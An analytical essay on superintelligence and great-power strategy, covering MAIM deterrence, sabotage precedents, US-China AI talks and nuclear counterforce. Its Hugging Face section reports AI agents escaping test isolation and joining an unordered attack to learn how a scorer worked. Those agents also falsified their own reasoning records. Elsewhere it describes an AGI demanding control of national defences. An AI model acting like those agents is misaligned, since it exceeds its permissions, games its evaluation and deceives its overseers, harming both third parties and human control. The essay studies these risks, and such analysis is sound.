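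Deterrence by denial, unlike deterrence by punishment, gives a state little reason to abandon its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 10 and giving up at 0, and that a failed attempt wastes money worth 1. If *s* is the probability that its rivals stop it, an attempt is worth 10(1 − *s*) − *s*, or 10 − 11*s*. The government should go ahead unless *s* is above 10/11, about 91 percent, so sabotage alone would deter it only if it were almost certain to work. If failure also led to a conflict, bringing the total loss to 10, an attempt would be worth 10 − 20*s*, and any *s* above 50 percent would deter it. A less reliable threat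 of sabotage therefore needs the fear of war behind it, which makes it resemble the older kind of deterrence. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence, including that the threat must outweigh what the other side stands to gain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow its research, and it might choose methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would at least know its intentions. These are real benefits, but they would only slow a race, which is less than the name "mutual assured malfunction" implies.

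### A one-in-four chance

Delaney restates MAIM as three premises and gives his own probability for each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He notes that Russia may have more reason to sabotage a rival, since it has no other way to compete.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (about 70 percent). He means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
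2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If both of these happen, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives about 0.25. The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
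| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China delays American AI and the United States does not back down | 17% |

Delaney emphasizes the 25 percent most, but the 17 percent matters as much to anyone deciding whether to encourage MAIM. By his estimates, the American government would refuse to yield to two out of every five effective Chinese campaigns.

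Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", but the probabilities can be multiplied even if they are not, provided that each one already assumes that the earlier premises are true. The three figures must still be consistent with each other, and the second and third are hard to set separately because, as Delaney himself notes, China is more likely to attack if it expects Washington to give way. Modest changes of opinion about American resolve can therefore change the result substantially. If the chance of American retreat were 80 percent, for example, China's willingness to attack might rise to 75 percent, and the result would be 42 percent. If the chance of retreat were 30 percent and China's willingness fell to 40 percent, the result would be about 8 percent.

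The estimate also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM's supporters, in which the threat of sabotage is so convincing that the United States never tries to race. China would then have no need to attack, and the second premise would be false. The 25 percent is therefore closer to the chance that China forces the United States to stop racing than to the chance that it deters the United States from starting.

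Delaney treats the merits of MAIM as a separate question. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would be the worst outcome should want to avoid sabotage, but people who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long delay might accept some sabotage to gain that time.

### Seeing the danger in time

A state can sabotage a dangerous AI project only if it recognises the danger. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that recognising it would be harder than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Governments can count chips and data centres, but AI also improves through new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data, which are much easier to hide. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than comparable American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and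 Trump administrations said the release surprised them. A sudden breakthrough might leave no time to react. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory can also steal from it.

Arnold worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing project and attack, or might overlook a new kind of model and lose everything. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real emergencies were rare. Suppose that a rival has a 5 percent chance in any year of being on the verge of superintelligence, and that spies give warning in 90 percent of the years when it is and 10 percent of the years when it is not. In 1,000 such years there would be 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds would be wrong.

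Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that in most forecasts superintelligence arrives months or years after recursion starts, which is enough time to respond, and that inspections would reduce the uncertainty. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without MAIM. But under MAIM governments are meant to prepare such attacks and regard them as legitimate, so a false alarm would be more likely to lead to one.

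A state that detected a rival's AGI would still have to judge whether the technology would give the rival a lasting advantage, which is harder than finding out whether the rival has built it. Participants in the RAND exercise that Predd and colleagues describe wanted the American government to be able to make that judgment quickly.

The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but AI improves by degrees, and Delaney suggests that a country could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the threshold, but add that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has been willing to test how much destruction that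 would take.

The comparison supports the argument less than it seems to. Everybody would notice if the American power grid failed, but mainly the company itself can see how much of its research it has handed over to AI. That amount is also rising gradually, as at Anthropic, and no particular level is an obvious reason to start a conflict.

### Dispersed laboratories and early attacks

Mazarr repeats another argument from his commentary with Rehman and Mueller, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government could make this even harder by training its models across many sites or in fortified underground data centres.

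Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI still depends on a few very large and vulnerable installations, and that moving or hardening them would take time that a country racing to build it could not spare. An attacker would not have to hit every installation. Delaney points out that China might only need to plant hidden faults in American models, or claim that it had, to make the Pentagon afraid to use them in weapons.

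This reply is convincing while a model is in training and needs a huge data centre. After training, copies can exist in many places, and a saboteur could not be sure it had destroyed them all. A state that relied on sabotage would therefore want to act early, when it had the least evidence that the project was dangerous.

Rehman and colleagues also warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides watch each other so intensely that they easily misread what they see. Once a country reached superintelligence, it could probably block an attack, so its rival could not safely wait for better information. Arnold's AI Frontiers article describes how this could become a spiral, with each government expecting the other to strike first and deciding to strike before that happened. Delaney adds that data centres also serve the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might see a limited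 attack on them as the beginning of a much larger one.

Hendrycks and Khoja think an escalation ladder that both sides understand would prevent this. Each side would begin with minor sabotage, warning the other that it had gone too far and leaving time to negotiate. They concede that a country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models.

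The ladder works as a series of warnings only if the victim knows it is under attack and who the attacker is. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja also say that sabotage can deter even when nobody can trace it. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project, but it can't serve as a warning, and engineers might blame a secretly damaged training run on their own error. A government would have to choose between hiding its attacks, which limits the risk of retaliation, and revealing them, which makes its demands clear.

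The mutual sabotage in Root's single-round game looks like MAIM, but if deterrence worked, the players would hold back for fear of sabotage.

### Earlier attacks on weapons programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. If such action is a familiar part of great-power strategy, MAIM may be less of a break with past strategy than its supporters think.

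In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Officials studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan, and President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union might help, but Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and in September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. The prospect of a Chinese bomb had alarmed American leaders, but they had not expected it to cost the United States its independence, which is what MAIM assumes a state would fear from a rival's AI.

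In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, destroying it before it began operating. But several historians of Iraq's nuclear programme argue that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret effort. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped that effort.

Iran's nuclear programme has suffered attacks at several levels of escalation. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a thousand centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed scientists and military commanders, and American bombers then struck three sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme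 by months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

Attacks of this kind usually delay the target's program. A delay could help the attacker more in AI than it helped Israel or the United States. If China were a few months behind, setting American research back six months might put China ahead, so Washington could see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China attacks while continuing to race, and he thinks China would probably have to offer to slow down as well.

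Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when it was attacked. The Soviet Union considered bombing China's nuclear sites during a border conflict in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but did not attack them. Every method on the ladder has a close precedent, but a standing threat by nuclear-armed great powers to sabotage one another's most valuable industry would not.

MAIM would also depend on nuclear deterrence. The United States could respond to Chinese sabotage with overwhelming force if it did not fear China's missiles. MAIM would therefore add a second limit on dominance to the nuclear one, and it would work only if China's nuclear deterrent survived at least until the AI race ended.

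### Protecting AI instead of threatening it

Two other RAND proposals borrow from the Cold War in a different way. One of them, Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, is modelled on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Once both superpowers had missiles that could survive a surprise attack, they had less reason to fire first in a crisis. An AI industry that could survive sabotage would give its owner similar confidence. Rideout is meant to avoid a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. It does not try to slow research.

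MAIM would instead require leaving data centres vulnerable to rivals. Delaney notes that anyone who wants it to work should build them in remote places, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can look inside and do damage. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly left cities exposed on purpose, so that neither superpower would doubt its ability to retaliate. The two camps disagree about whether to leave data centres exposed, like Cold War cities, or protect them, like Cold War missiles.

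Mazarr calls his own proposal Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that neither the United States nor China faces a single moment of defeat. He is more worried about an accumulation of separate dangers, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Under his proposal, the two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about China's progress and keep investing so as not to fall far behind. It would protect its computer networks, infrastructure and population against AI-enabled attacks, which Mazarr considers the most important element.

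A promise not to attack is easy to break, and Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work. He also wants to hide and disperse American AI while learning as much as possible about Chinese AI. These aims conflict if China follows the same advice, because each country would then know less about the other, and the fear he hopes to reduce could grow. His plan is the safer choice if AI progresses gradually, as he expects. If it doesn't, a country that had kept its promise might lose its last chance to prevent a rival's dominance, though its society would be better protected. He accepts that a sudden threshold on the way to superintelligence could change both governments' calculations.

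### The US-China dialogue on AI

Both MAIM and its alternatives need Washington and Beijing to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold regular discussions, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't imply that the talks are mainly about machines far more capable than people.

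The channel needs a good deal of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggests an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue during Trump's visit to Shenzhen that month and warned against illusions about how much the two sides disagree.

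After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding sounds much broader, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds.

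An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which would help with one of the dangers Rehman and colleagues describe. But it would not show Beijing how close an American laboratory was to automating its research, or give either side a right to inspect a data centre. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allow.

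## The argument that governments would no longer control strategy

Fearon, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree about what a state could do with superintelligence, but their forecasts all assume, perhaps wrongly, that governments will still decide when to threaten, attack or hold back. In a footnote in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI takes over military forces on a large scale and starts wars by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI with its own agency.

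Governments could lose control of strategy if AI systems pursued aims that nobody gave them, if companies owned technology that no government directed, or if individuals acquired means of mass killing that only states used to have.

### War as an instrument of policy

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer whose book *On War* appeared in 1832, after his death, argued that war is an instrument of policy. A government fights to achieve an aim, and that aim should determine how much force it uses and when it stops. If the fighting requires more sacrifice than the aim is worth, the government should make peace. Clausewitz knew that hatred and chance affect every war and that fighting has its own methods, but he argued that war's purpose comes from politics.

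Even if states want the same things from AI as from earlier weapons, the continuation thesis holds only if those wants still determine what happens. The threat of nuclear retaliation, for example, deters an attack only if whoever decides on the attack cares about losing cities.

AI would break the connection between war and government policy only if it started, widened or prolonged a war for aims that no government had set, and governments could not stop it. If a system fired at the wrong target and its government could stop it and apologise, that would be more like a missile malfunction or the act of a reckless officer. Even if governments did lose control, Clausewitz's claim that war continues policy might be half right, because an AI that used force to make people submit would be using war as an instrument of its own policy. But states would no longer be choosing the policy, so we could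 learn little about the war from their aims.

### A weapon that can change its purpose

Ben Zweibelson argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that existing strategic frameworks cannot manage AGI, by which he means AI far beyond human ability. People would be responsible if a nuclear war destroyed humanity, because bombs don't make decisions, but AGI could change its own purpose without its operators noticing. Engineers can find the part that made a car's brakes fail, but they cannot trace an AI model's decision to particular numbers among the billions inside it. Zweibelson expects them to understand even less as models improve.

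He describes three contests. People race to build AGI, then those who have it confront those who do not, and finally AGI turns against people. He thinks conventional strategy could help in the race, and he recommends familiar measures such as sanctions and export controls. A country that lost the second contest might keep using conventional strategy in desperation, but no existing theory of war would help against an AGI that nobody could restrain.

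Zweibelson expects such an AGI to wage "phantasmal war", an attack on a society's shared sense of what is real. The attack might combine untraceable cyberattacks and financial collapse with convincing forgeries, so that soldiers never leave their barracks. In one of his scenarios, China threatens Taiwan and 80 percent of Taiwanese people suddenly no longer want to resist. Most of the remaining 20 percent make little use of computers or certain social media. Fearon considers persuasion on that scale fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less willing to trust anyone.

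Zweibelson's argument is partly circular. He assumes that AGI would think in ways people cannot understand, which almost guarantees that human theories of war would fail. He also describes a war that nobody could detect, so nobody could find evidence against it. His contrast with nuclear weapons is much stronger, because it requires only that AI sometimes act outside its instructions, which has already happened.

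### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, got around these barriers. They left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

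Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and had started looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some recognised that this was outside their task and joined anyway. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others.

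They had also misunderstood the scorer. They already had answers it would have accepted, and the attack did nothing to improve their results.

So a large group of AI agents can organise a campaign that nobody ordered and continue it for days against a real target. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who had done it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, but those handling a related security problem in early July did not know what the messages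 meant.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese military network, Beijing might have had to choose a response before even OpenAI knew what had happened. An American denial would have been sincere but hard to believe. This is a particular problem for MAIM, under which rivals are supposed to interpret cyberattacks as deliberate warnings.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI would take control of strategy away from governments. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had given them. They controlled no weapons, often interfered with one another, and could not prevent OpenAI from stopping the tests and locking away the model mainly responsible. A military would presumably supervise armed systems more closely than OpenAI supervised this experiment, though OpenAI probably also thought its precautions were adequate.

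Wijk and colleagues spent only six days investigating at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. One investigator, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

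### Giving the machine its orders in advance

A government could also lose control by delegating too much. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts that AI will run the decisive opening battles of future wars. He thinks any military that makes its machines wait for human approval will lose. He reports that AI-assisted targeting already allowed American forces to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, about one every four minutes.

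Lacey wants people to keep control of the decision to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. Staff officers would also prepare the "commander's intent", a statement of what the AI should achieve and what it must not do. He expects this document to run to tens of thousands of pages and to guide the AI for the whole war.

Under this arrangement, political leaders would control the start of a war but could lose control soon afterwards. In one of Lacey's examples, AI commanders suffering heavy losses in the Taiwan Strait might abandon operations there and look for better opportunities elsewhere. Moving a war with China to another region could bring in new countries or threaten interests for which Beijing would risk nuclear war, so it is a political decision. Lacey would also let military systems defend themselves without permission if an enemy attacked.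 A machine would then have to decide whether an attack had begun, which people got wrong in the false alarms he mentions.

A government could order its AI not to exceed set limits without new permission. But waiting for permission might lose the government a battle, and fear of a faster rival would push it to drop the requirement. In Zweibelson's opening scenario, the American AGI asks for control of all the country's defences, insisting that nothing else can stop the Chinese AGI. It gets control in May 2030, and within twelve hours the Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and responds. The security dilemma could therefore lead states to stop making their own decisions.

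### Companies that set the pace

The Manhattan Project also depended on private companies such as DuPont, which built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the American government chose the goal, paid for the work and owned the bombs. AI companies choose their own goals, raise most of their own money and own the models they build. The government is an important customer and can restrict their exports, but it does not run their research.

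After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and said it would slow the development of new capabilities when its safeguards required it. It presents the delay as part of its own response, not as compliance with a government order. A private company was therefore deciding how fast to develop a technology that the White House considers essential to American dominance, and it could also decide when to resume the training runs. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that competition gives companies and countries reason to cut corners on safety, which suggests that voluntary pauses will be short if rivals do not join them.

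The federal government has mostly asked AI developers for cooperation. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that established a voluntary review of advanced models before release.

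On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document asks companies for:

- internal controls to monitor their models, including controls to prevent unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that the controls work
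- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the others

The accord creates no legal duties, though it says governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how companies should test their models.

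This evidence shows only that the American government has chosen not to take control, and it may still be able to. But officials who depend on companies to tell them what a model can do may not know when to intervene or what to order.

The companies' independence also affects how other governments see the United States. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI that an American company had built. Such doubt could make a company's breakthrough seem less threatening. It would also make an American promise to stop at a certain point less convincing, since companies would have to keep it.

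Vaynman and Volpe propose bringing companies directly into arms control. Their "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as watermarks or separate kinds of hardware. Companies might join to win government business or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. They would then help decide what governments could verify about one another, although governments would still supply much of the pressure to comply.

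### Weapons in the hands of a few people

Fearon worries more about AI putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups than about one great power using AI to conquer another. If AI allowed anyone to make and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he thinks it is obvious that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

He worries slightly less about governments. A state considering biological weapons has to fear retaliation and protect its own population from infection. Individuals and small groups may not care about either. So far, the difficulty of producing and spreading such weapons on a large scale has probably held them back, and work on that scale is also easier for the authorities to detect. AI could remove much of this obstacle if it made self-spreading diseases easy to devise, though experts disagree about whether anyone could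 design an effective pandemic pathogen.

An example with invented numbers shows why deterrence becomes less useful as more people acquire such weapons. Suppose a threat of punishment deters each possible attacker with a probability of 99.99 percent, independently of the others. If nine governments have the weapon, the chance that all hold back is about 99.9 percent. If 100,000 people have it, about ten would attack anyway on average, and the chance that everyone holds back is less than one in 20,000. Governments would have to replace threats that work well between states with controls on materials, better policing and faster vaccines.

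Governments would still make strategy in such a world, but protecting their people from other states would no longer be enough to keep them safe. Fearon also expects AI to help small groups spread distrust and weaken a society's ability to act together, including in dealing with AI. Some dangerous groups might have unclear ties to a foreign government, so a terrorist attack could start a crisis between states.

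Fearon sees some hope in the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China could similarly both want to restrict AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons. But much of the same biological research could also produce valuable medicines, and inspectors would find it very hard to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

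### Generals, proxies and private armies

States have never had complete control over the people who fight for them. In 1914 officers connected with Serbian military intelligence helped arm the assassins of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, probably without their government's approval. The killing led to a world war, but only because governments decided to issue ultimatums and mobilise their armies. During the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur publicly challenged President Truman's policy of limiting the war, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951. In 2023 the Wagner Group, a private Russian army, stopped fighting in Ukraine and marched towards Moscow. The Russian government survived and broke up the group.

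Governments have also taken over private organisations that became too important to leave alone. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army before the British Crown took over its territories in 1858. The American government took control of the railways in 1917, and in 1942 it stopped civilian car production so factories could make weapons. Someone who expects continuity can reasonably say that governments will take over AI companies too if a great-power war begins, and that a disobedient AI will be one more unreliable subordinate.

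The comparison works as long as the government is stronger than its subordinate. Truman could dismiss MacArthur because the army would obey the general who replaced him. A government can similarly dismiss an AI system if it can switch the system off and still defend itself. Once its forces depend on that system, switching it off during a war could lead to defeat. The government might be unable to dismiss a superintelligence that could resist.

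An AI's owners can test it thousands of times, retrain it and read records of its reasoning, which no president could do with a general. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack studied how to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Copies of one model can also fail together, whereas MacArthur's disobedience did not lead hundreds of other generals to disobey within days.

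Taking over a company would solve only part of the problem. The government would own the company's model but would also inherit any difficulty in controlling it. The takeover might also come too late. The United States took over its railways eight months after entering the First World War, and a lead in automated AI research could become decisive in less time. The government also could not recall a model that people around the world had already downloaded.

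The precedents are least useful for individuals with weapons of mass destruction, because they do not work for a state that could dismiss them or take over their business. Pirates are a closer comparison. Navies made the seas reasonably safe without catching every pirate, but one person who escaped with a contagious pathogen could kill millions.

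## Whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons

If governments keep control of their AI systems and one government reaches superintelligence first, what it could demand from a nuclear-armed rival would depend mainly on whether the rival could still retaliate after an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this more important than who wins the race. If the loser can still retaliate, it may have little influence abroad but can protect its own territory. If it cannot, the winner could dictate terms to everyone else, and states that foresaw this would take great risks to prevent it.

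The main positions therefore rest on different assumptions about whether a rival could still retaliate. Fearon expects the old limits to hold because he expects retaliation to remain possible. The complete monopoly Aschenbrenner describes would require a rival to lose that ability, while MAIM depends on China's deterrent lasting at least until the race is over.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways an attacker could defeat nuclear retaliation. It could destroy the rival's weapons before they are launched, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also disable the command system that orders a launch, or shoot down the missiles after launch. A state might instead weaken its rival gradually, without ever giving it enough reason to launch.

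### How close to perfect an attack would have to be

If a country keeps its nuclear weapons at 100 sites and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, one site survives on average. If each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that no site survives is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so the attacker would probably face retaliation. To have a 90 percent chance of leaving no survivors, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent against each site.

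| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Each attack also has several steps, and all of them must succeed. An attacker might have a 99.9 percent chance of finding a launcher, the same chance of reaching it before it moves, and the same chance that the weapon works. The attacker would then have a 99.7 percent chance of destroying any one launcher, but only a 74 percent chance of destroying all 100.

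Missile defence could make up for some failures in a first strike. If it stopped 90 percent of surviving missiles, a 99 percent effective strike would do as well as a 99.9 percent effective strike without missile defence. Pimpale therefore says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missile defence makes the whole plan viable. But this calculation assumes each target holds one missile with one warhead. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If it escaped and fired them all, a defence that stopped 99 percent of them would still let two through on average and have only a 13 percent chance of stopping every one.

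Real attacks would not be independent. Suppose the attacker relies on one AI model to tell launchers from decoys. The model has a 95 percent chance of working, in which case each attack succeeds 99.99 percent of the time. There is a 5 percent chance that the enemy has learned to fool it, in which case each attack succeeds only 80 percent of the time. The average success rate is still about 99 percent, and the average number of survivors is still about one. But the chance of no survivors rises from 37 percent to 94 percent, because most of the failures happen together. When the model fails, about 20 weapons survive. Extra warheads would help little if the same mistaken model chose their targets.

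A weakness shared by the defender's forces can help the attacker even more. If all 100 launchers wait for an order from one network, disabling that network could have the same effect as destroying every launcher. This is why nuclear powers try to use several kinds of weapon and several means of communication.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says most academics think it would, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. The American government has long preferred *damage limitation*, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Suppose AI let an attacker destroy 98 percent of a 300-weapon arsenal instead of 90 percent. Six weapons would then survive instead of 30. Few leaders would choose to lose six cities, but one who already expected a nuclear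 war might attack to avoid losing 30. An improvement like this could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it did not give anyone dominance.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are very quiet. Winter-Levy says submarines have so much trouble detecting one another that they sometimes collide.

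AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale expects AI to make satellites cheap enough to search the oceans almost continuously. He also proposes satellites that measure depth with lasers and can detect submarines up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. But the wakes appear only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and most underwater drones cannot stay out for long or communicate secretly over long distances.

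Defenders can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their navies can more easily attack drones searching for them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Nobody can make a similar forecast about a detection method that only a superintelligence would discover.

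Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, and AI is better suited to finding these. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China has shown its launchers in parades, which makes it easier to train an AI system to recognise them. An approximate location could be enough, because warheads could cover the whole area a truck might have reached since it was last seen. If the truck can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, that area is about 310 square kilometres after ten minutes and 2,800 after half an hour, so a more recent sighting would reduce the number of warheads needed.

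If the trucks drove twice as fast, each area would become four times as large. Defenders could also build dummy launchers, put netting over roads or hide trucks in tunnels. In a crisis, they could destroy some of the satellites. Winter-Levy points out that many of these measures need little technology, so a country could use them even if its rival were more advanced.

Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime. Most submarines would then be in port, bombers at their airfields and mobile launchers in their garrisons, so the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Russia and China could guard against this by keeping more of their weapons on the move. Such an attack would also be politically difficult, because a leader would have to start a nuclear war when there was the least reason to fight one.

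### Using AI to hide

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", making deception more effective instead of giving attackers perfect knowledge of the battlefield. Geist also thinks some of the attacker's problems may require too much computation for even extremely advanced AI to solve. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

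Iskander Rehman's Modern War Institute essay gives examples of such deception. AI could insert false images into a satellite feed or imitate a member of the enemy's nuclear chain of command. Underwater drones could give off signals like those of a missile submarine.

Suppose a country has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys, and an attacker's AI classifies each one correctly 99 percent of the time. On average, the AI would identify 99 real launchers and mistake nine decoys for real ones, so the attacker would strike 108 targets instead of 1,000. But the AI would also overlook one real launcher on average. If each strike had a 99 percent chance of destroying its target, the attacker would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers.

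Pimpale replies that the side with better AI would overcome countermeasures faster than its rival could invent new ones. A decoy that fooled last year's system might not fool this year's. The argument is plausible if the decoy only looks like a launcher, but less so if the defender can remove the evidence. A satellite image of a mountain may contain no information about which tunnel holds a truck, however intelligent the system examining it.

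Rehman expects AI to speed up the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, without settling it permanently. Either side might gain an advantage, but it could be brief and hard to recognise. He thinks this uncertainty could discourage a first strike, because neither side could trust its own information. It could also encourage both sides to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

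### Silos, warning time and command systems

A missile silo cannot move, and rivals usually know where it is, but its missile can survive an attack by launching before the attack arrives. Under a policy called *launch on warning*, a government fires when its sensors report incoming missiles, without waiting for an explosion. Pimpale thinks leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a launch, but missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in less than ten.

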